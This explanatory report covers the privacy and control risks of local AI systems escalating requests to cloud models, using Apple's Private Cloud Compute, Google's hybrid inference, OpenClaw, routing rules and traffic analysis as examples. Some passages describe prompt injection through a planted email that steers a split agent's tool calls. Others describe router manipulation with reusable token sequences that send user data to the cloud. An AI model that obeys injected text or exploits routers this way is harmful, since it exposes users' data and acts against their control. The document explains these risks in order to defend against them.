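# Control and privacy risks when local AI systems escalate to cloud models

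## How a local AI system hands work to a cloud model

Many AI systems now divide their work between a small local model and a larger, usually more capable cloud model. The local model runs on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, such as a phone, a laptop or an office server. The cloud model runs on a remote provider's servers. In escalation, the local side passes all or part of a request to the cloud model. This determines who can see the user's data. If the system can also act, such as by sending a message or running a command, escalation may also determine whose machine chooses the action.

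Suppose a tenant asks the assistant on a phone to summarise a long email thread with a landlord about a broken boiler, in which the tenant has mentioned a child's asthma. On a recent iPhone, the request goes to Siri, which uses what Apple (2026) calls a system orchestrator. The orchestrator draws on the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the user's content, and the App Toolbox, which is for actions inside apps. Both work entirely on the device. The orchestrator finds the messages by searching the index. A router then decides whether the request stays local or escalates to the cloud. If it stays local, the phone's own model writes the summary and the thread never leaves the phone. If it escalates, the phone encrypts the messages together with the question and sends them to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's cloud system for AI requests, which Apple designed so that the operator cannot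 read or keep them. A model there writes the summary, and the servers return it to the phone.

Whether a given thread is processed on the device or on a server is harder to predict. In the examples in Apple's privacy notice, an on-device model ranks notifications and a server model creates the images in Image Playground. Beyond these, Apple states only that the system "may send your request" when a task needs more computing power than the device has. A thread's length alone can determine where it is processed. Apple (2026) told developers that apps using its framework get a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 4,096 tokens on the device, or 8,192 on newer devices with the 2026 software, compared with 32,768 on PCC. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the smallest window holds about 3,000 words, including the answer. A few dozen emails with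 quoted replies would exceed that limit. Apple demonstrated the server model with a summarising app.

The payload is everything the device sends in an escalated request: the prompt, any context the software adds, the conversation history, tool results, and metadata such as size and time. Although the tenant typed only one sentence, the payload contains the whole thread, including the landlord's messages and the line about the child. It may also contain information that nobody in the thread wrote. The February 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which predates the new Siri, lists contact names, family relationships and the names of installed apps among the data a device may send with a request.

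### Why designers split the work

A phone has little memory to spare for a model. Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. The larger one has 20 billion, but it stays in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request. Small models do many everyday jobs well, but *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025), a paper on routing, notes that a small model may still fail on some prompts after engineers have tuned it for the task, because its capacity is limited.

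How much a user gains by escalating is less well documented. In its June 2026 overview, Apple compared each model with its predecessor and its two server language models with each other. Graders' overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10 per cent higher for the larger server model than for the smaller one. Apple did not compare a phone model with a server model in the overview, so these results don't show how much a handover improves the answer. Its engineers told developers that the on-device model might surprise them on certain tasks, and that they should measure before choosing.

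Systems also send requests to the cloud for reasons other than capability. Google's *Hybrid inference*, a guide for Android developers, lists reach and cost as the two main advantages of combining local and cloud models. The cloud serves phones that cannot run the local model, while local answers are free and work offline. The guide mentions privacy as a further benefit of staying on the device. This ranking matters because a system tuned for cost and capability will keep easy requests on the device and send hard ones to the cloud, whether or not they are sensitive. Price does not always favour the device, either. Apple charges eligible developers with fewer than 2 million downloads nothing for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), so the main limits on escalation in those apps are a daily cap per user and the need for a connection.

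### Four forms of split

In whole-request routing, either the local model or the cloud model handles the entire request. The router that chooses between them is usually a classifier, often itself a language model. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* describes how engineers train this classifier. They sample an answer to each training prompt from both models, label the prompt 1 or 0 depending on whether the local model suffices, and train the classifier to predict that label for new prompts.

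In a conversation, though, the request usually includes more than the user's last sentence. Apple's *Build agentic app experiences with the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a talk for developers, describes a "baton-pass" pattern in which the receiving model sees the full history and gives the final answer. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) gives the example of a crafts app in which a model on the device analyses the user's photos. The app then switches to PCC for ideas, and the server model has the full context of the analysis. A handover at the tenth turn can therefore expose the first nine. Apple's engineers point out that a developer can redact private details from the history before moving to a less private model, but the developer has to write that step.

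Fallback sends the same data because the local model is missing, busy or broken, not because the request is difficult. Google's interface for Android has four settings: prefer the device, prefer the cloud, only the device, and only the cloud. Under "prefer the device", the software automatically passes a request to Google's cloud-hosted Gemini model if the local model is unavailable or cannot support the request. Two tenants could use the same app on the same email thread, and only the one with the older phone would send it to Google. The "only the device" setting prevents this by returning an error instead. The app's developer chooses the setting.

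A local model can also keep control of a task and consult a cloud model about part of it. Apple calls its version "phone-a-friend". The first model opens a short-lived session with a second one, the two keep separate transcripts, and the first always writes the final answer. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys several variants that researchers have built. One, Minions, keeps long documents on the local machine and has the cloud model break the job into simpler pieces for the local model. Another, CoGenesis, sends only a general instruction and gets back a sketch, which the local model fills in with personal details. For the boiler thread, the local model might ask what a tenant can normally demand when heating fails in winter, then draft the reply itself, adding back the names, the dates and the mention of asthma.

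In privacy-conscious delegation, the local model rewrites a request so that the cloud model can help while learning little about the user. Its weak point is that the rewritten request can still reveal task intent, meaning what the user is trying to do and in what setting. Wang and colleagues give the example of a health authority that removes every hospital name and stock figure from a question about sharing out scarce medical supplies, but the question still suggests an emergency. Follow-up questions can add further clues, so the researchers judge privacy over the cloud-visible transcript, which is every message the cloud model receives and returns during a task.

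The last form is an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, with its planning on one machine and its tools on another. OpenClaw, an agent that people host themselves, often works this way. It runs on the user's hardware, connects to leading commercial models, and gives them a command line, files and a browser, according to *Get to Know OpenClaw Security*, a guide that its makers produced with AI assistance and checked against the source code. The cloud model outputs a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for "boiler". Software on the user's machine, which need not include a local model, runs the search and sends back the results, and the cloud model outputs the next call.

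A split agent changes the amount of data sent and also lets the cloud model direct the local machine. The model's output determines which files the machine opens next, and the machine then sends their contents to the provider. In the other three forms, software on the user's side assembles the data to send. Siri can work like a split agent, since Apple assigns "agentic tool use" to its largest server model while the App Toolbox stays on the device.

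### Where an escalated request goes

A trust domain is a set of machines and software that one party controls and within which that party trusts both data and instructions. For a self-hosted agent, the domain is easy to define. In its security guidance, OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator for each gateway, the program that links chat channels, tools and models, and advises people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways. There is little separation within the domain. According to OpenClaw's description of its trust model, an agent outside a sandbox can read every other agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts, unless the operator restricts it. A commercial model provider is outside the domain because the operator controls neither its machines nor its software.

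Apple's arrangement has more layers. Since June 2026 a request can end up in any of these places:

| Where the model runs | Whose machines | Whose software | What runs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | The user's | Apple's | AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, for tasks within the device's capacity |
| PCC in Apple's data centres | Apple's | Apple's | AFM 3 Cloud for general server work; ADM 3 Cloud for images |
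| PCC in Google Cloud | Google's, with NVIDIA processors | Apple's | AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and agentic tool use |
| An outside model service | The provider's | The provider's | Other companies' models, through Extensions or an app's own account |

A local AI system can hand work to shielded servers run by the device's own maker. Apple runs Private Cloud Compute (PCC), and Google runs Private AI Compute. Apple requires PCC to be stateless, so that nothing remains after the answer, whereas Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory that serves a user across devices.

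Running the same maker's software on another company's servers is newer and harder to classify. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says that it keeps complete control of the PCC software in Google Cloud and that Apple devices will trust only software it has cryptographically approved. If this holds, Google supplies the building and the machines but cannot see the data. However, the assurance now depends on components from Google, Intel and NVIDIA as well as Apple's own engineering. Apple wrote in June that the Google Cloud deployment would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so some early testers may have used it before every protection was in place. Apple released the new Siri to the public on 14 September 2026, according to its newsroom.

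Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, responded to privacy concerns by saying that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports. Even if the models are separate, who could access data on Google's machines depends on the shielding. For at least some features, Apple asks the user's permission before sending data to Google Cloud, as 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* shows.

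An ordinary commercial model service gives the weakest technical protection of the three. The provider's software handles the payload in readable form, and contracts and company policy determine what happens to it afterwards. These terms can be strict. When Apple first connected Siri to ChatGPT, 9to5Mac reported a special agreement under which OpenAI would neither retain Apple users' data nor train on their requests. Android's cloud fallback uses this kind of service. The safeguards Google describes for it, app verification and spending caps, protect the developer's account from abuse and unexpected bills. OpenClaw users typically connect with their own provider keys, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates the exposure of those keys as a critical threat.

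Developers can switch between these destinations with very little work. Apple's engineers moved an app from the on-device model to PCC by changing one line of code, and Anthropic's and Google's models plug into the same framework without changes to downstream code. The feature can look identical to the user even when the data goes to a different company.

### Who might misuse what crosses

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the setting it came from. For example, it is appropriate for a tenant to mention their child's asthma in a request to a landlord for heating. Storing that fact in a cloud model provider's logs violates the tenant's expectations, even if nobody publishes it.

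Wang and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious cloud provider, which follows the protocol and returns proper answers but may store and analyse everything it sees. This puts privacy at risk even without a break-in. They also assume that the local device is secure, so protection that works against a curious provider may do nothing for a user whose device an attacker has compromised.

An employee with access to the servers, or an intruder who has stolen that access, could misuse users' data even if the provider means to protect it. PCC's design aims to keep both out, but Apple tells users that an alert about PCC could, in very rare circumstances, mean that a sophisticated attacker is trying to compromise it. Encryption hides the text of the thread from observers on the network, such as an internet provider or whoever runs the café's wifi, but they may still see the destination, timing and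 approximate size of the traffic.

Governments can use legal orders to obtain the data a provider holds and, in some places, to make it start keeping more. They can therefore obtain much more when a local system sends work to a commercial service that stores logs than when it sends work to a system that keeps nothing readable.

An attacker can put an instruction in an email, a document or a web page, which a model may mistake for a command. This attack, known as prompt injection, requires no access to the device, the network or the servers. Anyone with the tenant's address could add such a message to the boiler thread. If the assistant only summarises, the likely damage is a false summary. If it is a split agent, the cloud model may read the planted text and output a tool call, which the tenant's machine will run unless something there blocks it.

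## How the system decides when to use the cloud

Whether the tenant's email thread leaves the phone depends on a rule that somebody wrote or trained in advance. Designers use five main kinds: a fixed list of features that use the cloud, a fallback for when the local model is unavailable, a classifier that predicts difficulty, a cascade that escalates when the local model's confidence in its answer is low, and a gate that checks for sensitive content. Only the sensitivity gate depends on how private the request is. Many products combine several rules, and the combination can send data to the cloud that one of the rules would have kept on the device.

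### A fixed list of features

The simplest rule assigns each feature to either the device or the cloud. For example, "Summarise" might run in the cloud and "Proofread" on the device. The rule ignores the content of the text, so it treats a shopping list and a medical letter the same way. Anyone who knows which features use the cloud can predict where their text will be processed. However, very private text leaves the device whenever the user picks a cloud feature, even if the local model could have handled it.

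In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested Apple's built-in AI features, called Apple Intelligence, on macOS 15.4, a 2025 release, and recorded which ones used PCC. Proofreading, rewriting and changes of tone stayed on the Mac, as did all the image features. Summaries, key points, lists, tables and custom instructions went to PCC. In the Mail app, automatic preview summaries stayed on the Mac, while user-requested summaries and suggested replies went to PCC.

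This division does not depend on how sensitive the text is. Making an email friendlier and summarising it both require a model to process the same email. Dittmar and colleagues were surprised that even fairly simple tasks, such as summarising a text, needed the server.

They also traced the software that makes the choice. On a Mac with its system protections switched off, they watched the messages between Apple's background processes while the Notes app summarised a text. Requests from any app go first to a process named generativeexperiencesd. Another, modelmanagerd, decides whether to use PCC. If the local models cannot handle that type of request, the request goes to privatecloudcomputed, which checks the server's attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running) and sends the data. The researchers confirmed that an iPhone with iOS 26.2 uses the same implementation.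 The user is not told about the decision.

The evidence suggests that an email went to PCC when the user asked for a summary or used Smart Reply, and not simply because it arrived. Dittmar and colleagues list the automatic preview summary, the only Mail summary that appears without a request, as local. Apple also says in the December 2025 version of its privacy notice that on-device models generate the preview summaries of emails, messages and notifications. Dittmar and colleagues do write that once a user turns Apple Intelligence on, all their emails are summarised and therefore sent to a PCC server. This is probably a mistake, since it conflicts with their own results.

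The same notice matches the list less well on proofreading. Apple says the device "may send" an email to PCC for proofreading or editing, whereas Dittmar and colleagues found that proofreading ran locally. Apple may have changed the feature between the two dates, or the location may depend on the email. The notice supports the second explanation, because it describes an on-device model that analyses whether each task can stay on the device, which would be a classifier rather than a fixed list. The researchers report only one result per feature, so their findings don't show whether a much longer email would have gone to PCC. Apple dropped the description of this model from the September 2026 notice, so users now have less of an explanation than they had a year ago.

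### What changed with iOS 27 and macOS 27

Apple's 2026 software moved image generation to the server and reorganised the writing features, so the 2025 list is out of date.

| Feature | macOS 15.4, as Dittmar and colleagues found | 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread, rewrite, change tone | Local | Part of Write with Siri on iOS 27; location not given in Apple's privacy notice |
| Summarise, key points, list, table, custom instruction | PCC | Writing Tools panel replaced on iOS 27; location not given in the notice |
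| Automatic email preview | Local | No longer mentioned in the notice |
| Mail summary on request, Smart Reply | PCC | Location not given in the notice |
| Image Playground and Genmoji (custom emoji) | Local | PCC |
| Photo Clean Up | Local | PCC in High Quality mode |

The image rows are the clearest. Genmoji moved to PCC along with Image Playground; Apple's overview of the models lists the same server model for both. The move also affected other companies' apps. In Apple's developer talk *Create high-quality images using Image Playground*, an engineer explains that it meant retiring ImageCreator, the interface apps had used to generate images directly in code.

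Mayo's *AI photo editing in iOS 27* reports that the photo-editing tools now use both local and cloud models. With the new Reframe tool, the phone sends the picture to a server when the user presses Save. Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects, has a Fast mode and a High Quality mode. Beebom's *How to Use Clean Up Tool in iOS 27 Photos App* reports that High Quality sends the image to PCC. On the Auto setting, the phone chooses the mode based on the image's complexity, according to Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27*. Clean Up used to run only on the phone, but where it runs can now depend on the photo.

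For text, the old rows no longer match the buttons people see. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) shows that the second beta of iOS 27 removed the Writing Tools panel and let users type a request to Siri instead. The system can't look up a free-form request by feature name in a fixed list, so it needs another rule to decide where the request runs. Some new features do have a stated location. For example, Apple (2026) says that Call Context, which finds a booking number in the user's mail when they call an airline, runs entirely on the device.

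### Fallback when the local model is unavailable

A fallback rule checks whether the local model is present, free and working. If it is, the system tries to handle the request locally; otherwise, it sends the request to the cloud. Google's "prefer the device" setting is a rule of this kind.

Developers can also write their own rules. Google suggests basing them on network delay, battery level, processor load or the complexity of the query. It says that Gboard, its keyboard, uses custom routing for proofreading and rewriting, and that Kakao Mobility, a South Korean transport company, uses it in a parcel service to extract names, addresses and phone numbers from customers' messages. Google does not say in its guide which conditions send a message to the cloud in either app. But if a parcel app took battery level into account, a customer's address could leave the phone because the battery was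 low.

Time limits create a similar problem. Suppose a developer gives the local model three seconds to summarise the boiler thread, and the phone is busy with a video call. The time runs out and the app sends the whole thread to the cloud. The next day, with the phone idle, the same thread stays local. Longer texts take longer to process, so the app will tend to send long documents to the cloud, and these often contain the most personal information.

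The safer alternative is to return an error, wait, or ask the user. Each makes the feature less reliable, so developers who want their app to work on every phone have a reason to avoid them. Apple's server features can take the more private option and return an error. When Dittmar and colleagues used an expired access token to make a PCC request fail, the Mac reported that the service was unavailable and did not try another provider.

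### Predicting difficulty and measuring confidence

A difficulty classifier reads the request before either model answers. It estimates the probability p(x) that the local model can handle request x, and compares the estimate with a threshold θ:

escalate x if p(x) < θ

Raising θ sends more requests to the cloud. The classifier can mistakenly keep a hard request on the device or send an easy one to the cloud. Developers are much more likely to hear about the first mistake, because the user gets a poor answer and may complain. After the second, the user gets a good answer and has no reason to complain, even though the data left the device unnecessarily. A team that tunes θ on user ratings will therefore correct the first kind of mistake but may never notice the second.

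A cascade waits for the local model's answer. If y is that answer and c(x, y) is a score for the model's confidence in it, the rule is:

keep y if c(x, y) ≥ τ; escalate x if c(x, y) < τ

Here τ is the threshold. A simple confidence score averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it produced, using the geometric mean:

c(x, y) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and its cube root is 0.6. This is below a threshold τ of 0.7, so the request escalates, even though the model gave two of the three tokens a high probability.

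The cascade has more information than the classifier because it can examine the local model's actual answer. Producing that answer takes time and battery power, and the device may then discard it. The confidence score can also be misleading. If the model is confident but wrong, the request stays private but the answer is bad. The model may also be unsure only about wording. A letter of condolence has hundreds of acceptable opening lines, so each gets a low probability, and a cascade that uses this score could send the letter to the cloud even though the local draft was good.

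### How a difficulty router can select for sensitivity

Neither threshold depends on privacy, but sensitive requests still escalate at a different rate from other requests if they are harder.

Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 150 are hard and escalate. Suppose that 30 per cent of the hard requests are sensitive, compared with 10 per cent of the easy ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Requests | Sensitive | Not sensitive |
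|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, escalated | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| Easy, kept local | 850 | 85 | 765 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 870 |

The router sends 15 per cent of all requests to the cloud. It sends 45 of the 130 sensitive requests (35 per cent) and 105 of the other 870 (12 per cent). A sensitive request is nearly three times as likely to leave the device, although the router made no mistakes and nobody designed it to look for private material.

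In general, if a share h of requests escalates, and s₁ and s₂ are the sensitive shares of the escalated and local requests, then the proportion of sensitive requests that leave is:

h × s₁ / (h × s₁ + (1 − h) × s₂)

This equals h only when s₁ and s₂ are the same. A company that says "85 per cent of requests never leave your device" could be telling the truth while sending much more than 15 per cent of the requests its users care about to the cloud.

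Hard requests to a personal assistant may be more sensitive than easy ones, because questions about a diagnosis, a divorce or a debt tend to come with a long history and need careful reasoning. Photo editing with Clean Up is a small example. Engadget recommends the Fast mode for removing a rubbish bin from a landscape and the High Quality mode for removing a crowd from behind a selfie. If Auto follows the same pattern, the photographs it sends to the server will contain more strangers' faces than those it keeps on the device.

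Sensitive requests can also be escalated less often than requests overall. If most hard requests were about mathematics or programming and only 5 per cent of them were sensitive, about 8 per cent of sensitive requests would go to the cloud, which is below the overall rate. The overall rate alone doesn't show which case applies, but a developer can find out by labelling a sample of requests for sensitivity, with the users' consent, and comparing the escalation rate for sensitive requests with the overall rate.

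### Checking sensitivity first

A sensitivity gate checks the request for private content and can keep the request on the device, no matter how difficult it is. The simplest version adds up a risk score and compares it with a limit. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI 2026, argue that such gates misclassify requests, either overloading the device or exposing private text. Their own gate can send the request to the cloud, keep it local, or have the local and cloud models collaborate.

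The PRISM gate begins with a program that finds named entities, such as people, places and organisations. Each category has a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers set in advance, with a person's name weighing more than a nationality. The risk score of a prompt P is the sum of the weights of the m entities found in it:

R(P) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ

The gate then looks for a first-person pronoun or a person's name, either of which suggests that the prompt is about somebody in particular. If it finds one, it flags every entity in the prompt for protection. Zhan and colleagues compare a user who plans to travel alone to Tokyo with a user who asks which country Tokyo is in. The gate flags Tokyo only in the first prompt because only that prompt contains the word "I".

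A small trained function turns the risk score and the flags into three numbers, and a standard operation called softmax converts these into probabilities for the three routes:

π = softmax(f(R, d)) = (π_cloud, π_collaborate, π_local)

Here d is the list of flags and f is the trained function. The gate takes the route with the highest probability, because choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities could send a sensitive prompt to the cloud. On the collaborative route, the device alters the sensitive details before sending the prompt, and the local model completes the cloud model's outline.

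The middle route is better than an all-or-nothing choice, but a gate that followed these formulas exactly could still miss private messages. For example, "My boss has found out that I'm looking for another job" contains no name, place or organisation, so the entity finder may return nothing. The risk score would then be zero. The word "I" would not raise it, because that word only causes entities to be flagged, and there are none to flag.

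Adding up weights also causes the opposite problem. For example, with invented weights of 0.2 for a city and 0.9 for a diagnosis, a holiday plan with six cities scores 1.2, higher than the 0.9 for a question about one person's cancer. The trained function also takes the flags as input, which may partly correct this.

The way Zhan and colleagues train the gate raises a harder question. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

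loss = task loss + λ × H(π)

The task loss measures errors in the generated answer. H(π) is the entropy of the gate's three probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Neither term penalises the gate for sending a sensitive prompt to the cloud. Taken literally, this training rewards whichever route gives the best answer, which will often be sending the unaltered text to the larger model. Anyone building on the design would want to add a penalty for exposing sensitive data, or a fixed rule that certain categories of data are never sent to the cloud.

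Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on synthetic prompts about medicine, tourism, banking and general knowledge. They report that it cut energy use and delay to 40–50 per cent of the levels of methods that add noise to prompts less selectively. For privacy, though, the gate's miss rate on real messages matters most, because these are full of hints, nicknames and half-sentences that an entity finder was not built to catch.

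### When rules combine

Suppose we add a gate before the difficulty router in the 1,000-request example, and it catches 80 per cent of sensitive requests. Ignoring false alarms, 36 of the 45 hard, sensitive requests now stay on the device and 9 go to the cloud. This cuts the share of sensitive requests that reach the cloud from 35 per cent to 7 per cent, but the local model now answers 36 requests that are probably too hard for it.

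A fallback to the cloud can expose more sensitive requests than the gate's mistakes do. In this example, the device keeps 886 requests, 121 of them sensitive. If the local model times out on one request in ten and the app sends those to the cloud without consulting the gate, about 12 more sensitive requests leave the device, in addition to the 9 the gate sent by mistake. The total rises to 21 of 130, or 16 per cent, and a test of the gate alone would not reveal the increase. To prevent this, the software can attach the gate's decision to the request, so that a request marked as local returns an error when the local model fails.

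Updates can undo a setting that worked. In the original example without a gate, suppose a new version raises the threshold and 100 of the easy requests now also escalate. If 10 per cent of them are sensitive, the number of sensitive requests sent to the cloud rises from 45 to 55, or 42 per cent of the total. Even if the threshold τ stays the same, a new local model may give lower confidence scores for equally good answers, so more of them will fall below it.

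Apple's platforms have already changed in this way, through new models and new options for developers. Before the 2026 software, a developer asked on Apple's forum, for a security and compliance review, whether the company's framework for on-device models ever sent user data to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In the thread *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, Apple replied: "PCC is never used. Ever." That reply applied only to the framework as it then stood, and in June 2026 Apple made PCC available through the same framework. An existing app does not start using the server until its developer changes the code, but a company that had approved every app built on the framework would now have to check each one.

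A change can also arrive without a new version of the operating system. In July 2026, 9to5Mac found that app updates had added features to iOS 26 that send data to Google Cloud, including a tool for generating shapes in Apple's office apps. Users learn of that new destination from Apple's permission prompt. But a change to the threshold for using the cloud doesn't alter any button and need not trigger a prompt.

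### Pushing a router towards the cloud

The failures described so far were unintended results of design. A router also reads text from outside the system, and someone who controls part of that text can try to influence the router's decisions.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) studied routers that choose between a cheaper model and a stronger, more expensive one according to how complex a query seems. It showed that an attacker can make a router choose the stronger model by adding a short sequence of tokens to a query. The sequence does not depend on the query, so an attacker can prepare it once and reuse it. The attack worked on several open-source and commercial routers, whether or not the researchers could inspect the router. Answer quality did not suffer, so a user would see nothing wrong.

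The routers in these experiments were built to save money. If the weaker model ran on the user's device and the stronger one on a provider's servers, the same manipulation would be a privacy attack, because choosing the stronger model would send the user's data to the provider. A stranger who wrote to the tenant could in principle include text that makes the thread look difficult. Shafran and colleagues did not set out to test this, and a sequence buried in a long email might have less effect than one added directly to a query. An attacker would also gain little from escalation alone, unless they could see what the provider receives or wanted to run up the developer's bill.

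An obvious defence is to filter out text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. Shafran and colleagues found that this does not work well, because they could make effective sequences with low perplexity.

Running a sensitivity gate first and making its decision final offers some protection even when an attack goes undetected. Text that fools the difficulty classifier cannot release a request the gate has held back unless it also fools the gate. With a score like PRISM's, adding text cannot lower the total because no weight is negative, although the trained function that takes the score as input might still respond in unexpected ways. The gate protects only what it recognises as sensitive. If it misses the mention of a child's asthma in the boiler thread, a manipulated classifier can still send that text to the cloud.

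## What data leaves the device

Once the router chooses the cloud, software on the device assembles the payload. For the tenant's boiler thread, it might contain these layers:

| Layer | Example | Who or what determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed or spoken request | "Summarise this thread" | The user |
| Added context | The emails, an attached inspection report, text on the screen | The assistant, which looks for relevant material |
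| Conversation history | Earlier questions about unpaid rent | The app's developer, who decides how many turns to resend |
| Tool results | Calendar entries about the repair visit | The model that called the tool |
| Metadata | App names, location, account or device identifier, network address | The operating system, the app and the network |

The user directly controls only the first layer, and the second is growing as assistants gain access to more of the device. Apple (2026) advertises the new Siri's awareness of what is on the screen, and Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that the assistant needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, points out that Siri and Spotlight now share one interface, so a user who pulls down the screen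 to find a contact also invokes Siri. The more an assistant can search, the more it can add to a payload, although access on the device does not mean that data leaves it.

An ordinary commercial model service can read the first four layers in full and any metadata the app attaches. It can also see an account or key that identifies the customer, who in many apps is the developer rather than the user. PCC should hide the content from Apple, its operator, but Apple may still collect the approximate size of the request and response, the features used and the time taken. An intermediary can hide the user's network address from the final recipient, as Apple does when a user sends an image to ChatGPT.

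A payload can identify a person even when it omits the account name. Apple (2025) says it processes Siri requests under a random identifier instead of the user's Apple Account. According to its February 2026 Siri policy, this identifier changes several times an hour, which makes it harder to link one day's requests to the next. But the boiler thread probably contains the tenant's name and address, so anyone who can read it knows whose it is.

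### What AppleStorm found in Siri's traffic

*AppleStorm*, a talk Yoav Magid gave at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, examined the data that Siri sent from a Mac. Magid works for Lumia Security, an Israeli company that sells tools for monitoring AI use at work, so his employer benefits if built-in AI features look risky. But his slides name the servers and the data sent to each, so other researchers can check the findings.

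In a blog post with the same title, Magid (2025) explains how he read the traffic. He used mitmproxy, a program that intercepts encrypted connections, on a Mac running macOS Sequoia. This worked for Siri's search servers, but connections to another server, guzzoni.apple.com, used certificate pinning, so the Mac accepted only a specific certificate and rejected the proxy's. Magid switched off that check with Frida, a tool for altering running programs. He had no documentation for the data format and had to work out what some fields meant, so a few of his labels may be wrong. However, the text of a message or the coordinates of the café where he was working would be hard to misread.

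Saying "Hello" or asking for the time produced no traffic. When Magid asked about the weather, the Mac sent the search server his precise location and a list of his weather apps, including one inside a Windows virtual machine. When he asked about email, it sent a list of his email programs. He also found details of audio playback and the title of a confidential document from the note-taking app Notion. The data sent to guzzoni included the names of open apps.

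Siri also sent the text of a dictated WhatsApp message and the recipient's phone number to guzzoni, a server outside PCC. CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence's data handling* (2025) states in one paragraph that the messages went through PCC and in another that the data flowed outside it. WhatsApp still encrypted the message on its way to the recipient, but Apple received a separate, readable copy.

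When Magid blocked the connection to Apple, Siri still sent the WhatsApp message. The Mac had already determined the app, the recipient and the text, so it did not need the server. In his slides, Magid classifies messaging, email and calendar requests as on-device tasks, but lists data that went to Apple in each case. A feature can therefore do all its work on the device and still send data elsewhere. A count of escalations would not include these transfers, because no work passed to a cloud model.

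Two similar questions fell under different privacy policies. "What is the weather today?" went to Siri's servers under the Siri policy, while "Ask ChatGPT what is the weather today?" went through the Apple Intelligence service under another. Magid found that Siri also sent copies of ChatGPT requests to its own servers.

Lumia reported the findings to Apple in February 2025. According to Magid, Apple acknowledged the problem in March and said it would work on a fix, but in July it attributed the behaviour to other companies' use of SiriKit, the system that connects their apps to Siri. This explanation does not account for all the evidence, because Magid saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage and with a test app he had built from Apple's documentation. Apple told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and that its policies disclose the practices. EFF, a US digital-rights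 group, also reads the Siri policy as covering dictated messages. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether Apple needed the data and whether users could have understood that it was leaving their devices.

### What has changed since AppleStorm

Apple has since replaced the Siri that Magid tested, so his results do not show whether the new version still sends a copy of dictated messages to guzzoni.

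Apple discloses some of the metadata he found. Its February 2026 policy for the old Siri lists installed apps, favourite music and podcasts, and the device's location as examples of data Apple may receive, but does not list open apps or document titles. Under the same policy, Apple may keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years by default. EFF's guide states that Apple stores the transcript of a dictated message only if the user opts in, but in the policy that condition applies to audio recordings.

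A Siri question can now involve a third set of terms, Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated October 2026. Under these terms, Siri may send all or part of a request to Apple when it needs information from the web, and Apple may store what it receives. If the tenant asks what the law says about a broken boiler in a home with an asthmatic child, PCC might delete the question after answering it while Apple keeps a search query containing the same details.

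Apple has also widened its use of data that users volunteer. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that Apple now asks users during setup to share text and audio to improve Siri and its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, reviewers can see related context, such as contact names and installed apps, for users who opt in to the older Siri and Dictation programme.

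### Why agents send more than chatbots

When a cloud model plans an agent's work, the software on the device often sends it everything that came before at each step, not just the latest tool result. If the starting context has c tokens and each of n − 1 tool results adds r tokens, the n calls send a total of:

n × c + r × n(n − 1)/2

A hypothetical task starts with 2,000 tokens of context and makes ten calls to a cloud model, each of which leads to a 1,000-token tool result. If every call resends the context and all earlier results, the device sends 65,000 tokens, of which only 11,000 are distinct. The first result is sent nine times. If one provider receives all ten calls, the repetition reveals little new information but can leave more copies in logs. If the software switches providers for the eighth call, the second provider receives the results of the first seven.

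A hybrid agent can avoid much of this by planning on the device. Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVSCOPE*, studied a design in which a local controller, run by a small local model, plans the task, calls the tools and keeps the records. It consults a cloud model only for subtasks it cannot handle. The controller assembles each payload as follows:

P = Pack(r, τ, W)

Here r is the user's request, τ is the subtask for the cloud model, and W is the working state, which holds the user's profile and information from earlier tasks. Because the controller's goal is to complete the task, it tends to include anything that might help.

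To find a dentist, for example, the cloud model needs a rough location and the type of treatment. The controller might also send the user's insurance number, which is irrelevant to the search, or a full home address when a neighbourhood would do. It might also include the free hours that the user listed last week for a client meeting, so the cloud provider can receive information that the user gave for a different task.

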